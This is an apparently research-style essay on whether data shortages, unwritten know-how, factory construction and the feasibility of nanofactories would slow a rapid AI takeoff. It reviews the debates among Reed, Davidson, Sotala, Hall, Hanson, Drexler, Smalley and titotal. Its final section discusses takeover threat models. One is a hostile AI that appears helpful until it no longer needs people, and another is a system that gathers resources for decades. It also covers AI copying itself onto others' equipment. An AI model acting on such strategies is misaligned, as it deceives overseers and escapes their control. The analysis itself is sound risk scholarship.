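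Reed argues that the usual answer, that future models will learn much more from each example, does not help if there are no examples. He also doubts that AI systems could simulate the missing experience, because they would already need to understand a task to simulate it well. He cites a finding that even in programming, where checking is easiest, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known benchmark.

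Some information does not exist until people act. Customers may not know what they would pay for a new product until someone offers it, so no simulation could provide the answer. Reed concludes that AI systems will have to learn most jobs by doing them as they are used across the economy, which will be slow and expensive.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* also reports Tom Davidson's reply to this view. His models of a software intelligence explosion assume no such delay. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than self-driving cars have needed. Davidson infers from this that much more efficient ways of learning are possible, and he expects AI researchers to find them soon. An AI system that had learned to learn in many digital settings might then need only a little real-world experience to master a physical job.

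Davidson also expects money to help, telling Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. They can build practice environments, which work like video games with a score, and have models generate mathematics problems, keeping only those whose answers pass a check.

Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds such environments for leading AI developers, sees limits to how fast this can go. He says the work depends on scarce human experts and that rushing it produces "slop". Reed considers what would happen if every TSMC employee wore a camera and explained their work. He thinks gathering enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and such setbacks would add several years to a takeoff.

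Some unwritten knowledge is easier to collect than this suggests. Anthropic describes a team working on rare diseases who found that Claude approached a diagnosis differently from a doctor. The team interviewed one expert, wrote down the expert's method step by step and taught it to Claude, which then performed well. The expert had learned the method from real patients, but Claude did not have to repeat that experience. Where good human experts exist, copying their methods may take weeks rather than years, but going beyond them would require new experience.

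The protein results are also weak evidence against Reed's view. GPT-6.2 is a general model, yet it designed new protein shapes that worked in the laboratory, so some ability carries over to fields far from programming. But biology has large public databases of measured proteins, and few other fields have anything similar.

Reed's argument does not rule out rapid progress in AI research itself. He told Transformer that even AI research requires practical skills that AI systems must learn from experience, such as running huge clusters of chips, but AI companies can record their own staff doing this work.

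How long the rest would take depends on how soon each job gives feedback. A million copies of an AI system, working for a million customers, could gain a million days of experience in one day if the company could use what they learned. That would be enough for jobs whose results appear within hours, such as answering customers' questions or repairing software. It would help much less with running a company for decades or finding out which medicines slow ageing. Transformer suggests that testing those medicines might take 60 years. Old business and medical records could shorten some of these waits, but they cover only the decisions and treatments people have already tried.

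## Could a capable system use existing tools or skip to new ones?

People have already built factories, laboratories and data centres, so a capable system could pay to use them instead of building its own. It could also look for a way to make things without large factories.

### Trading with the human economy

In "Engineering Utopia" (2008), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argues that an AI system would gain more from trade than from doing everything itself. As Sotala explains, while one system works on its own software, the rest of the economy is also improving software and everything else the system might need. The system therefore does best to concentrate on its strongest skill, sell the results and buy the rest.

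A system can gain by buying existing tools even if it is better than people at everything. Suppose it designs medicines ten times as fast as people do, and pumps twice as fast. Its lead is larger in medicines, so it gains by spending its time on them, selling them, and buying pumps. This reasoning depends on the system's time being scarce. A system that can copy itself could put one copy on each job, but only if it has enough chips to run them.

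Tomasik considers this one of the more convincing objections to a sudden takeoff by a single AI system, which would have to outpace billions of people and all their equipment. But Tomasik also thinks an AI system with only human-level ability might copy itself across the internet and take control of other people's equipment, which would not require rapid self-improvement.

Buying existing capacity saves years of construction, but only until the supply runs out. Even if AI companies outbid phone makers for every advanced wafer, further growth would have to wait for new factories.

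Hall also describes how AI systems could come to need people less. They could share ideas with one another much faster than with people, so a community of them might grow very quickly. In one scenario, it grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion within ten years, doubling roughly every seven months. Recent progress makes this seem less far-fetched than it did in 2008. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency every four and a half months. If the computing power needed to run each AI system kept halving at the same rate, the original chips could support the equivalent of Hall's 5 billion people after about six and a half years.

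Sotala imagines a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person and wants to hire someone. A job that takes another digital mind what feels to the employer like an hour would take a human what feels like a month and a half, so such minds would soon prefer to deal with one another. *Human-AGI Integration and Trade* adds that they would buy from people only what they couldn't yet make, and would gradually learn to make all of it.

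Sotala concludes that AI systems might at first do best by trading with people, and later take off together as a community that has little need for people. But their speed advantage applies only to mental work. Sotala notes that for anything that needs manufacturing, they might as well order from humans.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

AI systems that stopped trading with people would have to take over people's physical jobs, and Vinding objects that much of the know-how for these jobs is unwritten. Sotala replied in 2017 that companies would collect the missing data. After DeepMind's software made Google's data centres more efficient, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company might ask Google to install more sensors where the software lacked information.

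Sotala also expected companies to reorganise their work to suit AI, which would make some of the old know-how unnecessary. In Amazon's warehouses, software already assigned each item a storage place and directed workers around the building. The arrangement made little sense to people, but a system that runs such a warehouse doesn't need to learn how an experienced storekeeper would have filled the shelves.

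Robotics has since progressed more slowly than Sotala's examples suggested. Uber was trying to replace its drivers, but it sold its self-driving division in 2020. Waymo, however, now carries passengers without drivers in several American cities. Sotala wrote that Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, was fully automating its factories, but the company still employed hundreds of thousands of people in 2025. Amazon announced its millionth robot that year and still had about 1.5 million employees.

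The reply also assumed that companies would spend several decades installing sensors before AI became generally capable. Instead, AI systems learned to write large programs and prove famous theorems within nine years, while most physical work is still unrecorded. Sotala was probably right that machines can learn unwritten know-how from data, but AI systems are becoming capable before that data has been collected.

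Until they arrive, an AI system can use this know-how without learning it, by hiring the people who have it. An oil company does the same when it employs an engineer who knows which knobs to turn. This strengthens Hall's argument for trade in the short run, and means a lack of know-how need not slow an AI system that pays for it.

### The cost of self-sufficiency

Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, argues that people who write about the future expect too much self-sufficiency, or autarky. Early human tribes made nearly everything they used. Modern factories buy parts from all over the world, because the gains from using specialists far exceed the cost of transport. Hanson points out that hardly anyone wants to build a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica or under the sea, though either would be easier to build than one in space. He accepts that self-sufficiency is physically possible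 but expects groups that trade to stay far ahead of groups that don't.

Hanson applies this to small factories that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. By his figures, manufacturing accounted for about 15 per cent of economic output, and manufacturing equipment for only about 5 per cent. Precise control of atoms would directly make only the equipment cheap. Making the rest of manufacturing cheap would also require automating quality control, waste management and error correction, which would take much more advanced AI than existed at the time.

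These percentages measure what a society would save while making the same amount of goods, not how fast its output could grow if factories could copy themselves within days. The need for advanced AI is also a weaker objection here, because the question is what such AI could do.

General-purpose chatbots have disproved Hanson's forecast that many specialised programs would together become much smarter than people long before any single program could pass for human in conversation. But the companies that make these chatbots depend on TSMC's chips, and TSMC depends on ASML's machines, so even the most general software still relies on the worldwide division of labour.

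In a 2008 exchange about the essay, Hanson added that automated factories need not be locally self-sufficient, because each could specialise and ship parts to the others. Yudkowsky answered that ordinary computers did most of their work on their own chips and seldom sent it to distant specialised machines. He admitted that this proved nothing about factories, and the comparison is weaker now that people send many of their hardest computing jobs to distant data centres full of specialised AI chips. Hanson replied that computing and manufacturing were probably each well adapted to present conditions, and doubted that anyone knew in which direction future conditions would change them.

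Specialised factories that trade may well be more productive than self-sufficient ones, but their reliance on trade offers people little protection. As a commenter on *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky* objects, interdependence doesn't help people once they are no longer part of it. Machines could become independent of people while still depending heavily on one another.

### A factory that fits on a desk

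Eric Drexler proposed a more radical way to avoid waiting for factories. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described assemblers, tiny machines that would build things by guiding molecules into precise positions. He later proposed combining vast numbers of small machines in a "nanofactory". The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a device, possibly small enough for a desk, that would need electricity, cooling and simple chemicals such as natural gas, and could make more nanofactories as well as other products.

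Drexler expects such factories to be fast because their parts are small. A robot arm a millionth of the usual size, moving at the usual speed, has a millionth as far to go, so it can make a million times as many movements in the same time.

Even at that speed, a single tool would be too slow to make anything large enough to see. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and a tool that placed a million atoms a second would take 1.6 billion years to assemble it. Making a gram in an hour would take about 14 trillion tools, far too many to build one by one, so the tools would have to copy themselves. In Drexler's example, a machine of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, there would be 68 billion machines after ten hours and more than 14 trillion after a little over twelve.

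Yudkowsky argues in *Total Nano Domination* that a nanofactory with a library of designs would remove the need for an industrial base, because it could make its own successors. By contrast, someone who received a modern computer in 1950 probably couldn't use it to take over the world, because nobody could build the chip factories needed to make more. At present, a laboratory that improves a battery by 50 per cent must still find a way to manufacture it. With nanofactories, everyone who had the new design could start making the battery at once.

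The same essay gives reasons to doubt a sudden change. A machine might make 50, 90 or 99 per cent of itself and still need an expensive chip from outside. Suppose each machine costs $100,000 and suppliers can provide at most $1 billion worth of parts a year. The suppliers can support 20,000 new machines a year if outside parts make up half of each machine's cost, and a million if that share falls to 1 per cent. Even then, the number of machines cannot keep doubling unless the suppliers expand too.

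Yudkowsky also thinks design would remain difficult after manufacturing became easy. Computers let programmers control every bit, yet making software do what people want still takes millions of programmers. He criticises Drexler for assuming that when a part fails, it does so visibly, immediately and without side effects. An AI system could do much of the design work, but it would still have to find faults in machines too small to inspect with ordinary instruments.

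### What bacteria show

Bacteria are the best evidence that tiny machines can copy themselves quickly. In good conditions, *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can divide every 20 minutes. It builds thousands of kinds of molecule with atomic precision, using little more than sugar, salts and water. Fast self-copying is therefore physically possible and doesn't always require a large factory.

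But bacteria make copies of themselves, whereas an industrial base has to make whatever its owner wants. Engineers can give bacteria new genes and have them produce insulin, but no bacterium makes a computer chip or an electric motor. Bacteria's soft parts also work differently from the rigid ones Drexler proposed. Molecules drift through a cell until they meet the right partner, and many reactions go wrong, so the cell must keep repairing and replacing its parts.

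We also can't judge from bacteria how hard self-copying is to design. Yudkowsky calls their self-copying "a misleading coincidence", because evolution builds reproduction into nearly everything, however complicated it is. Evolution had billions of years to work on reproduction, and an engineer would normally leave it out of a machine.

### Drexler against Smalley

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley did not believe molecular assemblers could work. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters between the two men.

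Smalley originally objected that the "fingers" moving atoms around would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where a reaction happens and too sticky to let go of the atoms they carried. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole reactive molecules in the right position to react through ordinary chemistry, much as enzymes do in cells.

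Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He wrote that they work only in water, and that living things, despite their variety, cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler wanted something that worked without water but was as selective as an enzyme, he would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries.

Drexler replied that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. He said conveyors would bring molecules together in a dry, computer-controlled system, and exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley, unpersuaded, compared the plan to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He thought the reactions that would work reliably this way would make "a very, very short list".

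Smalley overstated the point about water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in other liquids with almost no water. But he was right that Drexler had calculations and no working example. Drexler said that a nanofactory would take several stages of engineering, beginning with molecular machines that work in liquid. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, later found little consensus about whether such manufacturing is feasible, how anyone would develop it or when.

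### From simulations to experiments

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal looked for laboratory evidence. "Diamondoid" here means stiff, diamond-like materials. In the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration planned to place atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, and then run many tools at once. It hoped to finish these steps by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030.

Nearly all of its work was theoretical. One study simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing one to your hand, gluing it to the wall and then tearing your hand away. With a germanium tip, the tool pulled the carbon back off in four out of five simulations, and with a silicon tip it always did. The study also found that two tools could stick together if they touched. A later, more detailed simulation found that the germanium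 tip worked every time, but titotal doubts that result.

Only one team in the collaboration, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty in Nottingham, did experiments. After ten months, it had only a few blurred images of a diamond surface, so it could not have checked whether the atoms were in the right place. The team switched to silicon, which is easier to clean and image, and had more success. The difficulty with diamond had not appeared in any of the simulations.

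titotal guessed that, at the 2023 rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Earlier forecasts had been far too optimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

Laboratories have since made progress on the first step. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reports building carbon structures on hydrogen-covered silicon with atomic precision. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) explains the inverted method, in which tall molecules standing on the surface are the tools and a flat area of the microscope's tip, a few nanometres wide, is the workpiece, whereas normally a sharp tip works on the surface. When a tool touches the flat area and pulls away, it can leave two carbon atoms behind or take a silicon atom with it.

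These results weaken titotal's description of the field as "fairly dead". They also show that at least some of the reactions Smalley doubted can work. But adding or removing a few atoms at a time is still very far from building a machine that can copy itself.

One reader replied that the rate of human research was the wrong measure, and asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. The reader guessed a 50 per cent chance that they would produce a very powerful nanofactory of some kind, but only about 5 per cent that it would be diamondoid. titotal expected them to fail, because they would have to wait either for human technicians or for a specialised automated laboratory that would probably take more than a few years to build. The reader thought a year or two might be enough if people followed the machines' instructions.

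Both admitted they were guessing. Companies have built data centres and robot factories in less than a year, so the reader's estimate for the laboratory is plausible. But the experiments could begin only once the laboratory was finished, and nobody knows how many rounds they would take.

In other replies to the LessWrong version of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one reader points out that designing nanomachines may require far more computing power than exists, but nanomachines may be the only quick way to get that power. Another asks why anyone would start with tiny machines, when larger self-copying ones should be easier to design. Large machines would lose the speed that comes with small parts, but engineers already know how to build and repair them.

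Readers also disagreed about what the failure of one shortcut would prove. One imagined a passenger who predicts that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, then, when an expert says the boilers are fine, predicts that it will hit a sandbank instead. The passenger may still be right, but everyone else should become a little less confident that the ship will sink. Another reader replied that the real prediction was sabotage, and that a clever saboteur doesn't need any particular method. That is a fair reason to keep worrying, but it doesn't show when the sabotage would happen. A forecast that an AI system will skip years of construction needs at least one method that works within those years.

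### Would people keep a hold on AI?

If no such method works in time, AI systems will need human industry for a while. The commenter on Sotala's essay, apparently Tomasik, thought this would rule out a takeoff in minutes or days but agreed that a slower one can get out of control. Tomasik's own essay describes a way this could happen that requires neither a sudden leap in intelligence nor a new kind of factory. Machines first become valuable trading partners, then put people out of business by being more productive, and gradually gain political power.

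Machines' dependence on people gives people power only if they can refuse to cooperate. Machines could not easily do without human workers soon, since even ten million humanoid robots would replace only about one in a hundred. But no single worker or supplier has much power if others will take the job. Chip-making equipment gives people more power, because only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and a few governments could stop it from selling them.

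Those governments would also need a reason to act while AI was making their countries richer. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that a hostile AI system which needed a complete robotic supply chain would seem friendly and helpful until that supply chain could run without people. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that such a system could spend years or decades quietly gathering resources and influence. Waiting would also be risky for the system, because people could use the time to study it, improve their safeguards or replace it. But a system's good behaviour while it depends on people is weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

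People would also come to depend on AI. If hospitals, banks and power grids relied on the same AI systems, switching off those systems could do enormous harm, and the harm would grow with each year of profitable trade.

Tomasik mentions the European conquest of Native Americans as a case of one group displacing another, and early Virginia shows how quickly dependence can end. The English settlers who founded Jamestown in 1607 depended on the Powhatan people for much of their food. In the winter of 1609 the Powhatan cut them off, and most of the settlers died. Ships brought supplies and more colonists the next year, and by 1646 the English had defeated the Powhatan and made them subjects of the king. The Powhatan had no way to stop the ships when they withheld their corn. A country that refused to supply an AI system would have the same problem if another country were willing to supply it.
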